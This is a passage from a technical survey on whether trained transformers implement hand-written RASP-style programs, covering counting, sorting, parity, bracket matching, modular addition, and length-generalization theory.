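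| Task | Full size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram, no start token | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Most frequent | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

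Accuracy on reverse and double histogram collapses without the second layer. The other drops are smaller, and "most frequent" loses less than two points with one fewer head. For these tasks, the program's size is at best a rough guide to how many layers and heads a trained network needs.

Sort is the clear exception. The rank-based program needs two layers, but a single layer did just as well. Its attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had apparently learned bucket sort: count how often each symbol occurs, then write the symbols out in order. For an alphabet of three letters, this is also a short RASP program, in which `length` is the number of tokens:

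```
all    = select(1, 1, ==)
n_a    = length * aggregate(all, tokens == "a")
n_b    = length * aggregate(all, tokens == "b")
result = "a" if indices < n_a else
         "b" if indices < n_a + n_b else "c"
```

On cbab, `n_a` is 1 and `n_b` is 2, so position 0 gets "a", positions 1 and 2 get "b", and position 3 gets "c". All the averages use the same selector, so one head can compute them together, and the MLP does the remaining computation. However, the program needs a line for every symbol. The training data had 100 symbols, which a trained MLP can evidently handle. The rank-based program was designed to work for any alphabet, but that generality gave no advantage on the training data.

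One layer can also be enough for reverse in a different setting. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained one-layer sequence-to-sequence transformers, which write their output one token at a time, to reverse strings of a's and b's. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at the lengths used in training, a range of only ten, but the networks failed on anything longer. These results don't conflict with those of Weiss and colleagues, who used a different architecture and different data, but together they show how much the required size depends on the set-up.

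### Training a network to follow the program

If a trained network does not implement the hand-written program, it may be unable to represent that program, or training may have found a different solution first. Weiss and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities for double histogram, sort and "most frequent" by supervising the attention patterns as well as the outputs. They trained one network per task, with a penalty for the squared difference between each head's attention weights and the weights the program prescribes.

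The supervised networks reached 99.9%, 99.0% and 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns close to the program's. On "most frequent", the network was four percentage points more accurate than the best one trained without attention supervision, although it also trained for 250 epochs instead of 100. A transformer of this size can therefore represent the program's attention patterns, and gradient descent can find them with supervision, but without it the networks learned different patterns.

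*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach with a new language and compiler. ALTA programs compile to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, so they can contain loops, which RASP does not allow. The layer's MLP carries out a list of if-then rules. Besides training a network on the program's outputs, a researcher can run the program on every training input, record all its variables before and after each step, and train the network on these records. Shaw and colleagues call this trace supervision. In their experiments, they used it to train only the MLP and took all the other weights from the compiler.

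They tried it on parity, with three programs:

- **Sequential, relative positions:** each layer passes a parity bit one place to the right and flips it if it meets a 1. On 1 0 1, the bits start as 1 0 1, become 1 1 1 after one layer and 1 1 0 after two, and the last bit is the answer.
- **Sequential, absolute positions:** this is the same procedure, but it finds the neighbour on the left by its position number.
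- **Sum and modulo:** one attention head counts the 1s, and the MLP looks up whether the count is odd.

All the compiled networks made no errors. Shaw and colleagues then trained networks on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The table also gives the range of results for eight ordinary networks, which were trained only on inputs and outputs. These eight differed in depth, position encoding and whether their layers shared weights.

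| Training | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, sequential, relative | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace, sequential, absolute | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Trace, sum and modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Inputs and outputs only | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

Trace supervision taught the MLP a fully general parity procedure when the program used relative positions. With the other two programs, the training data did not determine the weights that handle positions or counts of ones above 20, because no training string had more than 20 positions. For the MLP, Shaw and colleagues prove that if a rule or condition could be deleted without changing any result on the training data, the compiled weights are not a strict local optimum of a regularized training loss, even when each weight is varied on its own. When they deleted every rule that the training data never triggered,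 the shortened programs failed on the same inputs as the trace-trained networks.

The ordinary networks with relative positions behaved like the sum-and-modulo program. They handled longer strings only when those had no more ones than the strings seen in training. On strings with more ones, they gave the same answer to every string with a given number of ones, so their accuracy swung between 0 and 100% as that number increased. Some had 40 layers with shared weights, enough to run the sequential program on every test string, but they didn't learn it.

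This evidence is only behavioural, since nobody looked for a count inside these networks, but it counts against the idea that programs with fewer rules are easier to learn. Training favoured sum and modulo, which has fewer layers but needs 31 rules for this training set, over the sequential program, which needs 7. Shaw and colleagues found something similar on SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their compiled program solves every example but takes up to 512 layers, and ordinary networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalized poorly.

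Trace supervision makes learning much easier by splitting a long computation into separate one-step problems and supplying the attention ready-made. Its success shows that an MLP can learn the steps from data, but it doesn't show that a whole transformer could assemble them.

### Starting from the program and training from there

Lindner and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They took networks that already ran a known program and used gradient descent to squeeze them into fewer dimensions. A single matrix *W* maps the original residual stream of *D* dimensions to a smaller one of *d*. Every layer writes through *W* and reads through its transpose. All the compiled weights stay frozen, and training changes only *W*, to minimize

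$$L = L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \left(h_i - \hat h_i\right)^2$$

The first term measures errors in the output. The second compares the output of each layer *i* in the compiled network, $h_i$, with the corresponding output in the compressed network, so training explicitly rewards staying close to the original computation.

The fraction-of-x network shrank from 14 dimensions to about 6 with no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, *W* mostly mapped the three variables that matter (the input code for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) to separate dimensions. The codes for the other letters disappeared, since the task never needs them. The position codes had overlapping directions, which is superposition. The input code for "x" and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, did worse because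 it keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not the task depends on them.

The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled network's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's rank. The compiled network gives every possible rank its own dimension, while the compressed one seemed to store the rank as a number along a single dimension.

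Gradient descent changed how the network stored a variable, even though the weights were frozen, training started from a correct program, and departures from that program were penalized. Ordinary training has none of these constraints. But if Lindner and colleagues are right about the rank, the four lines of the sorting program still describe the compressed network, and only a researcher who expected a one-hot code would conclude that the program was gone.

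### Two ways to count

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied the histogram task in much more detail. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32, and varied the embedding size, the number of hidden units in the MLP and how the network mixes positions. They found two strategies for the task.

`selector_width` uses relation-based counting. Attention makes all the comparisons, and the MLP needs only one hidden unit to compute the count from the attention weight on the start token.

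Inventory-based counting leaves the comparisons to the MLP. Take the input A B D D B B. Every position averages over the whole sequence and gets 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. The residual stream adds the position's own token with weight 1. The MLP has a hidden unit for each letter *t*, which computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{amount of } t - 1)$$

At a position holding B, the unit for B gets 1 + 3/6 − 1 = 1/2, and the unit for D gets 2/6 − 1, which is negative and becomes 0. Only the unit for the position's own letter is nonzero, and multiplying its value by the length gives 3. This is the same idea as bucket sort, with uniform attention followed by a table in the MLP.

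The architecture largely determines which strategies a network can use. With softmax attention and a start token, networks could count with very few hidden units. Without the start token, softmax networks approached full accuracy only when the embedding size and the number of hidden units were both about 32 or more, the number of distinct letters. A softmax head can only average, so a signal shared by every token comes out unchanged and carries no information about the count.

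Behrens and colleagues confirmed the strategies by feeding the MLP artificial mixtures of token vectors. In a start-token network with two hidden units, the predicted count depended on how much of the start token was in the mixture. In networks without a start token, it depended mainly on how much of the letter supplied by the residual stream was in the mixture.

Attention maps alone can be misleading about which algorithm a network uses. In one of these inventory networks, the head gave more weight to equal tokens than to different ones, much like the selector in the RASP program, but the MLP counted from an inventory.

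Behrens and colleagues note that RASP implies a single head needs a start token to solve this task, but their constructions work without one. This is possible because the input length is fixed at 10, whereas RASP programs have to work at every length. If the length can vary, a softmax head computes exactly the same averages for aab and aabaab, so a network with no start token and no position information couldn't distinguish a count of 2 from a count of 4.

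It is not clear which strategy a network uses when it has room for both. The weights of such networks showed traces of both, and Behrens and colleagues leave open whether the networks combine the two. The researchers also wrote weights by hand that let a start-token network solve the task with only four embedding dimensions. No training run found a solution that small, perhaps because it requires very high numerical precision.

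### Many ways to match brackets

The textbook method for checking nested brackets puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives. A transformer using this method would have a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether training normally produces such heads. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer to predict closing brackets in strings shorter than 28 tokens, which had two types of bracket nested at most four deep.

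All the trained networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have stack-like attention. Their attention patterns also varied greatly with the random start. Over 40 starts, the average squared difference between two networks' second-layer patterns on one 16-bracket string was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for networks without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

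Wen and colleagues explain why so many patterns work. If the first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket, the second layer has to find the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair must cancel in the head's output, because otherwise the residue from hundreds of pairs in a long string would outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket. They prove that, under mild conditions, this balance is necessary for optimal predictions at every length, and that it is also sufficient with suitable embeddings and a large enough MLP.

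Even uniform attention can satisfy the condition. In a prefix such as `[()`, the round brackets cancel and leave one square bracket that opened at depth 1. The current depth is also 1, so the MLP can compute that the next closing bracket must be square. In RASP terms, the network keeps a count of opened minus closed brackets for each type and depth, or eight counts for two types and four depths. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these networks still predicted over 99% of the brackets correctly.

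None of this shows which algorithm the other networks had learned. Their accuracy fell on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, and it improved when Wen and colleagues added a training term that encourages balance, so the cancellation was probably only approximate. The study does show that attention patterns alone are not enough to identify the algorithm. Wen and colleagues also prove that a single weight matrix is not enough, because two networks pruned from the same large random transformer can compute different functions and still share any one matrix you choose.

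### Addition by rotation

In all these cases, the alternative to the expected program was another program that a person could easily have written in RASP. Modular addition is different. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A very simple RASP program does this by copying both numbers to the last position and then applying the elementwise function `(a + b) % 113`. If both numbers were categorical, Tracr would turn that function into a lookup table with 12,769 hidden units, one for each pair.

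Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the pairs. It memorized them quickly but got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and his co-authors then worked out the algorithm from the weights:

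1. The embedding turns each number into angles. For a frequency *k*, it stores the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values to obtain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using the identity
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
with $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, and the matching one for the sine.
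3. The output layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, added up over several frequencies.

The cosine is largest when *c* is the right answer. Going once around the circle brings back the same angle, so taking the remainder needs no separate step.

The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. When the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

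Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence about what a trained network computes. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

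Later work suggests that the method is common but not fixed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same trigonometric features in two-layer networks without attention and attributes their emergence to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights favour certain frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in their models, and that others obtained qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. It argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them all.

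### Which mismatches count against composition

The cases differ both in the kind of mismatch and in how well anyone has established it.

| Case | Expected program | Trained network | Kind of mismatch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, compressed | rank as a one-hot code | rank as one number | encoding | layer outputs |
| Sort, one layer | compute ranks, then move tokens | count each symbol, then look up | algorithm | attention patterns |
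| Histogram, no start token | compare tokens in attention | inventory in the MLP | algorithm | attention and tests of the MLP |
| Parity | pass a bit along | count the ones, then look up | algorithm | test accuracy |
| Nested brackets | attend to the last unmatched bracket | varies with the random start | unknown | attention patterns |
| Modular addition | add, then take the remainder | rotate around a circle | primitive | weights and ablations |

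A trained transformer that encodes a program's variables differently from the hand-written version still implements the same program, because all the variables are present and depend on each other in the same way. The different encoding is therefore consistent with the claims that the network composes known primitives and that it runs this particular program, though it makes the variables harder for researchers to find.

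Finding that a trained transformer uses a different algorithm from the hand-written program refutes only that program, because the algorithms found, such as bucket sort and inventory counting, also consist of selecting, averaging and elementwise functions. But these findings make it less likely that each task has one program that researchers could work out in advance, since the learned algorithm depends on the alphabet, the width of the MLP, the presence of a start token and sometimes the random seed.

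These algorithms also expose a loophole in RASP, which allows any function in the MLP as a single step. They keep attention simple and do most of their computation in the MLP. The parity networks behaved as if they had a lookup table with entries for 0 to 20 and nothing sensible after that. Describing this as "count the ones, then take the remainder modulo 2" makes it sound like a composition of two primitives, and would wrongly lead a researcher to expect the right answer for 21 ones. A short program is a good explanation of such a network only if its elementwise steps are simple or it states the range over which they hold.

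Modular addition refutes the claim that a list of primitives drawn up beforehand is enough. RASP could express the trigonometric method, since sines and products are elementwise functions, but the natural program treats the whole sum as one step, and the trained network's trigonometric operations all fall within that step. The broader claim holds up well here, because the network's behaviour reduces to a short sequence of understandable operations that people recognized once they had looked.

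That reply risks making the composition account unfalsifiable, because someone can call anything a network does a new primitive. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by deriving predictions from their proposed primitive, such as which frequencies the network could lose without performing worse. Finding the same primitive in other tasks would support it further.

For most of the tasks they tried, Weiss and colleagues established only that the attention patterns did not match: the histogram without a start token, double histogram, "most frequent" and both Dyck tasks. Any of the three kinds of mismatch could be responsible. The mismatch on sort has a likely explanation.

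## Which programs training finds: tests on longer inputs

Comparing a trained network with a hand-written program tests only for that program. To find out whether training has produced any general program, experimenters usually test the network on inputs longer than any it saw in training. They can do this because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so its weights define a function on strings of many lengths. The network should keep working on longer strings if it has learned a general procedure, but fail if it has learned a rule tied to the training lengths. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, describe length generalization as the accepted sign that a transformer has learned an algorithm rather than a length-dependent heuristic.

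Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one given number to another, such as from 2 to 5. One procedure is to look up the two given numbers and the last number written, stop if the last number written equals the second given number, and otherwise write the next number. No step depends on the length of the sequence. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize to other lengths at all. The architecture can therefore support a general procedure, but the training data must rule out shortcuts.

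### RASP-L and its conjecture

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks would turn out like counting. RASP-L therefore leaves out the arbitrary elementwise functions and position arithmetic that make RASP too permissive. Its variables are eight-bit integers, and a program can only compare one position number with another or move to the next or previous one. All attention is causal. RASP-L makes one addition, allowing `aggregate` to return the minimum or maximum of the selected values as well as their average.

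The conjecture concerns GPT-type transformers trained until they are nearly perfect on inputs like those in the training data. Such a model is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. **Realizability:** a single causal transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
2. **Simplicity:** a simple RASP-L program expresses this computation.
3. **Diversity:** the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that would agree with the task on the training inputs but not beyond them.

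The conjecture is based on a toy model of learning in which "Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program which fits the training set". Zhou and colleagues consider this mechanism plausible but propose only the prediction about behaviour.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" tests whether transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. The researchers chose seven tasks and could write such a program for four of them. They trained every model from scratch with learned position vectors, on examples whose lengths ranged evenly from 1 to a maximum. They packed several examples into each training sequence and shifted them by random amounts so that every position vector received training. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

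| Task | Example | Simple program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | yes | trained to 50, near perfect at 100 |
| Most frequent token | a b b c b a c b > b | yes | trained to 10, median of 50% at 60 |
| Copy, all tokens different | a c d b > a c d b | yes | trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | yes | trained to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
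| Copy, only two symbols | a b a > a b a | no | failed |
| Addition | 54 + 37 > 91 | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 0 > even | no | no better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show the effect of RASP-L's restriction on position arithmetic. The induction program is enough if all tokens differ, but in the string "a b a a", the letter "a" occurs three times with different successors, so matching on the token does not determine what to copy next. The model must compute its place in the string and fetch the token at the corresponding place in the input, which requires position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Addition has the same difficulty because each output digit depends on two input digits at corresponding places.

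### Rewriting the task

If the conjecture is right, rewriting a task so that it has a shorter program should make the models generalize better. Zhou and colleagues tried this on addition by placing a marker letter before each digit, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. The model can then find matching digits by looking for the same letter. They also tried writing the answer from right to left, as b1a9. Each carry depends on the digits to the right, so in the usual order the model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it can write the first digit, which takes a much longer RASP-L program.

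With the marker letters, models using either order generalized to longer sums when the numbers were random, but random sums rarely need long carry chains. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains, models using the usual order did not generalize at all, while most runs with the reversed order were perfect once the training sums had more than 40 digits. Zhou and colleagues then changed the training data for the usual order so that all lengths of carry chain were equally common, and the models began to generalize to these sums too. This fits the third condition, because shortcuts that ignore long carries fail on the new data.

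For parity, the model writes intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before the answer. Each bit in the input gets a marker letter, so 0 0 1 1 0 becomes a0b0c1d1e0. The model first writes "+" for even, then writes each 1's marker letter followed by the updated parity ("−" for odd), which gives + c − d +. The last sign is the answer. Each step needs only the previous sign and the next 1, so no single pass through the network has to process the whole string. Some runs trained on strings of up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings, and all runs did when the training length reached 40.

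Scratchpads do not always help. For the task of finding the most frequent token, Zhou and colleagues designed one that seems natural to a person but requires a more complicated RASP-L program than giving the answer directly. It slowed training and reduced accuracy on longer inputs, even for the final answer. This is good evidence for the conjecture, because the common view that intermediate steps make problems easier implies the opposite result.

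### Could the conjecture have failed?

The weakest part of the test is how Zhou and colleagues decided which tasks were simple. They tried to write a short program for each task and sorted the tasks by whether they succeeded. They acknowledge that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, for reasons similar to those that make the shortest description of a string uncomputable. Program length is also only a rough measure of the network required, because one layer can sometimes carry out several lines.

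A defender of the conjecture could therefore explain away two kinds of contrary result. If a model failed to generalize on a task with a short program, the defender could say that the training data were not diverse enough, and nobody can calculate in advance how much diversity is enough. If a model generalized on a task without a known program, the defender could look for one. It is hard to prove that a task has no program because RASP-L has no complete formal definition.

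Some of the predictions were nevertheless risky. In one experiment, a transformer had to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in the training data, so checking all the bits and checking only the first 15 fit the data equally well. A rival theory holds that transformers learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the data, and this polynomial ignores bits that never change. In RASP-L, checking all the bits takes one line, which searches for a 0, while leaving out the last five takes extra code. The trained transformer gave the right answer on every test input with a 0 among the last five bits. This is only one task, but the two theories made opposite predictions and RASP-L's was correct.

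### A version that allows proofs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting dialect that compiles exactly into softmax transformers. Because C-RASP is precisely defined, they could prove that some tasks have a C-RASP program and others do not.

A C-RASP program for majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, takes three lines:

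```
n_a      = number of positions so far with token "a"
n_b      = number of positions so far with token "b"
majority = n_b < n_a
```

No step in the program depends on the length of the input. On the string a b b a a, `n_a` is 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and `n_b` is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2. The program takes its answer from the last position, where `n_b` is less than `n_a`, so it accepts the string.

Parity does not fit this pattern. On strings made up only of a's, a program that compares the length with a few constants divides the possible lengths into a few ranges and gives the same answer throughout each range. The correct answer for parity changes with every additional "a", so the program would need a new constant for about every two letters.

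Huang and colleagues also added two kinds of position test to the language. "Periodic" tests check, for example, whether a position is odd or even. "Local" tests check whether another position is a fixed short distance away, which lets a program find an "a" directly followed by a "b". With a periodic test, a program can recognize even-length strings of a's, since the last position gives the length. Huang and colleagues prove that a program still cannot compute the parity of the number of a's once other letters can stand between them.

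### The idealized learner

No one can yet prove much about gradient descent on a transformer with several layers, so Huang and colleagues analysed a simpler learner. For each number *n*, it considers transformers with room for *n* tokens. It sees the correct output for every input of length up to *n*/2 and chooses a transformer that reproduces all of them exactly. Among the transformers that do, it picks one that is almost as simple as possible. The penalty for complexity adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights and the term

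$$\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j}\left|\,p_1^{\top}K_{l,h}^{\top}Q_{l,h}\,p_j\right|^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position *j*, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head *h* in layer *l*. Each summand measures how strongly position alone makes the head link position 1 with position *j*. The penalty discourages links between distant positions that never occurred together in training. The learner is restricted to transformers in which these effects depend only on the distance between two positions.

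A second difficulty is that each *n* gives a different transformer, with more position vectors than the last. To compare them, Huang and colleagues defined the limit transformer, a mathematical object that represents a sequence of ordinary transformers and accepts inputs of any length. It has a fixed width and precision, but each head can add a function of the query and key positions to its attention scores. Researchers use limit transformers only in proofs and don't train or run them.

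The theorem concerns limit transformers whose position vectors repeat with a fixed period and whose added functions depend only on distance and are zero beyond some fixed distance. It states that two things are equivalent:

- A limit transformer of this kind computes the task.
- The learner's transformers stay below some fixed level of complexity as *n* grows, and beyond some length $N_0$ every one of them is correct on all inputs up to its full length *n*, twice the length it was fitted to.

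The proof's main idea is that the complexity penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite input length. Once the training data includes inputs longer than all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Every C-RASP program with periodic and local position tests translates into a suitable limit transformer, so writing such a program is enough to get the guarantee. To prove that a task has no suitable limit transformer, Huang and colleagues imagine that Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob the second half. If a suitable limit transformer computes the task, Alice can send Bob everything he needs to compute the activations in his half in a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length. But to copy an arbitrary string of *N* bits, Bob would need all *N* bits. These limit transformers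 therefore cannot copy arbitrary strings with repeated tokens, nor can they add numbers of arbitrary length. These are two of the tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had failed to find a program.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The learner sees every input up to a given length, fits them perfectly and finds an almost minimal solution. It also uses a penalty that ordinary training lacks, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect. The theorem's model of the transformer leaves out layer normalization and multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$, and it does not rule out a transformer generalizing from length *n*/2 to *n* on a task with no program.

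### How well C-RASP predicts

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training transformers in the ordinary way on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and the decisive test used inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The regular languages were a hard case for earlier theories because transformers fail on some that look very easy, while LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, do well on all of them.

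They found programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized only on the 13. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions, although for some of these tasks they predicted failure only because they had found no program. The theory also predicted which tasks would work without position vectors, namely those whose programs need no position tests. Standard measures of language complexity predicted the results much less well.

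One of the failures is deciding whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b", in strings of a's, b's and e's. C-RASP can't do this because it can only count, and the number of a's and b's doesn't determine which came last. Someone relying on intuition would have wrongly predicted success, because the task seems easy and a machine with two states can do it.

The agreement is impressive, but Huang and colleagues chose their training settings in a way that made it somewhat easier to achieve. They tried settings in order of increasing size until one performed well at lengths up to 100, twice the training length. A success therefore shows that some reasonable setting generalizes, but doesn't show that a typical one does.

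### Parity: expressible but hard to learn

Parity is the clearest case in which a transformer can express a program that training does not find. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a simple RASP program computes parity at every length, and that Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes it using layer normalization. Chiang and Cholak also found that training could not reach such a solution in practice.

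Hahn and Rofin explain this with a measure called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. For majority, the string 11100 has a sensitivity of 3, because flipping any of its 1s changes the majority, and 11111 has a sensitivity of 0. For parity, flipping any bit of any string changes the answer. Averaged over all strings of length *n*, the sensitivity is *n* for parity, about $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, and 1 for the task of reporting the first bit.

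By Hahn's earlier result, one flipped bit among *n* normally changes the network's later values by only about 1/*n*, so the network has to magnify this change to give a different answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{blow-up}^2\right]\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}$$

where *C* depends on the sizes of the weights, *H* is the number of heads, and the blow-up measures how strongly layer normalization magnifies small differences. For majority the right-hand side stays small at every length. For parity it grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings need ever larger weights or ever more magnification.

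A network that magnifies tiny differences in its input also magnifies tiny differences in its weights. Hahn and Rofin's second theorem gives a lower bound on how much the output changes, on average, when all the weights move a very small distance in a random direction. Suppose the outputs are 1 and −1 and the network is wide compared with its depth. On long enough inputs, the average squared change is then at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity this bound is about 1, however small the move, so the change does about as much damage as making the network always output 0. For majority the bound shrinks to zero as inputs get longer.

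Practically any small change to weights that compute parity on long strings therefore makes them compute something else. Gradient descent moves in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to find or keep such weights. Hahn and Rofin measured this steepness in trained networks and found that it increased with the training length for parity but not for majority. The problem is mild on short strings, which is consistent with the perfect scores of Shaw and colleagues' networks on strings of up to 20 bits. A scratchpad removes the problem because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

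The theorem describes the area around a solution, not the path training takes, so it helps explain the failure but does not strictly prove it. Sensitivity also cannot fully explain why transformers fail on longer inputs. Copying a string with repeated tokens has low sensitivity, because each output token depends on only one input token, but models still fail at it. The difficulty there is finding the right position, which C-RASP captures and sensitivity does not.

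### How long the training inputs must be

The guarantee of Huang and colleagues holds beyond some length $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that $N_0$ cannot be computed for C-RASP in general. The paper considers a learner that knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program and sees the right answer for every string up to some length. To be sure of the program, the learner needs strings long enough to distinguish any two non-equivalent programs within that size limit. No algorithm can compute the required length, even for programs that nest one count inside another only once.

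The proof turns equations into programs. Take the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

A string with 2 x's, 3 y's and 6 z's can encode 2 × 3 = 6. C-RASP can check that a string has this form by comparing counts along the way, and it can check addition too. So for any polynomial equation, we can write a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a whole-number solution. If the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects everything. If the length bound were computable, a computer could decide whether any such equation has a solution by trying all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this.

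Computable bounds do exist for simpler languages. Yang and colleagues report that Chen, Ma and Li found them in 2025 for programs with a single level of counting and for some with two. Yang and colleagues study a fragment called C-RASP₊, in which programs can only add counts and compare the total with a constant. It cannot express majority, but it matches transformers that round every number, including those inside attention, to a fixed precision. For this fragment, strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are always enough and sometimes necessary. For example, one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the programs "at least 1,000,000 a's" and "never accept" agree on every string with fewer than a million letters.

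These bounds are worst cases, and transformers often generalize after training on strings of 50 tokens. The bounds matter more for a puzzle about using C-RASP to predict generalization. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task of accepting strings with an even number of a's, up to 2*k*. For any fixed *k*, C-RASP can express this task by listing the allowed numbers (0, 2, 4 and so on). The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize, but in experiments they generalize poorly.

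Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by program size. They prove that any program for this bounded parity task, in C-RASP₊ or with a single level of counting, must grow in proportion to *k*, while a program that checks for more than *k* a's grows only with the number of digits in *k*. They also prove that the number of training strings sufficient for learning is exponential in the size of the program, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. The proof uses compressed strings, which store a million a's as "a" and the number. If two programs of a given size differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, so the learner needs only strings with such descriptions.

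They trained the same four-layer transformer on bounded parity and on two counting tasks, with *k* from 2 to 64, and tested it on strings up to three times the training length. On the longest strings, accuracy on both counting tasks stayed above 93% for every *k*. On bounded parity it was 93.1% for *k* = 4, 84.2% for *k* = 8 and 74.2% for *k* = 64. A model that checked only the upper limit would do better than the last figure, getting at least 75% right, because half the test strings were correct and a quarter had an even number of a's but too many.

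The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The exponential number is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that training needs so many strings. From *k* = 16 upwards, the transformers did not fully learn bounded parity even at the training lengths, so part of the problem is fitting the training data. Still, the result brings back program length as a factor, which was central to Zhou and colleagues' conjecture but missing from the C-RASP version. For some tasks, researchers can now prove how long the shortest program must be.

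Henry and colleagues study how the number of training strings trades off against their length, for fixed-precision transformers and a learner that draws random weights until it finds some that fit the data. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that never returns to a state it has left. A difference between the learned machine and the correct one may show up only after, say, 10 changes of state. With two letters in the alphabet, each random letter triggers the next change with a probability of at least 1/2. In the worst case, only one in 1,024 strings of length 10 triggers all 10 changes, but at least 59% of strings of length 20 do. Doubling the length of the strings can therefore greatly reduce the total amount of data needed.

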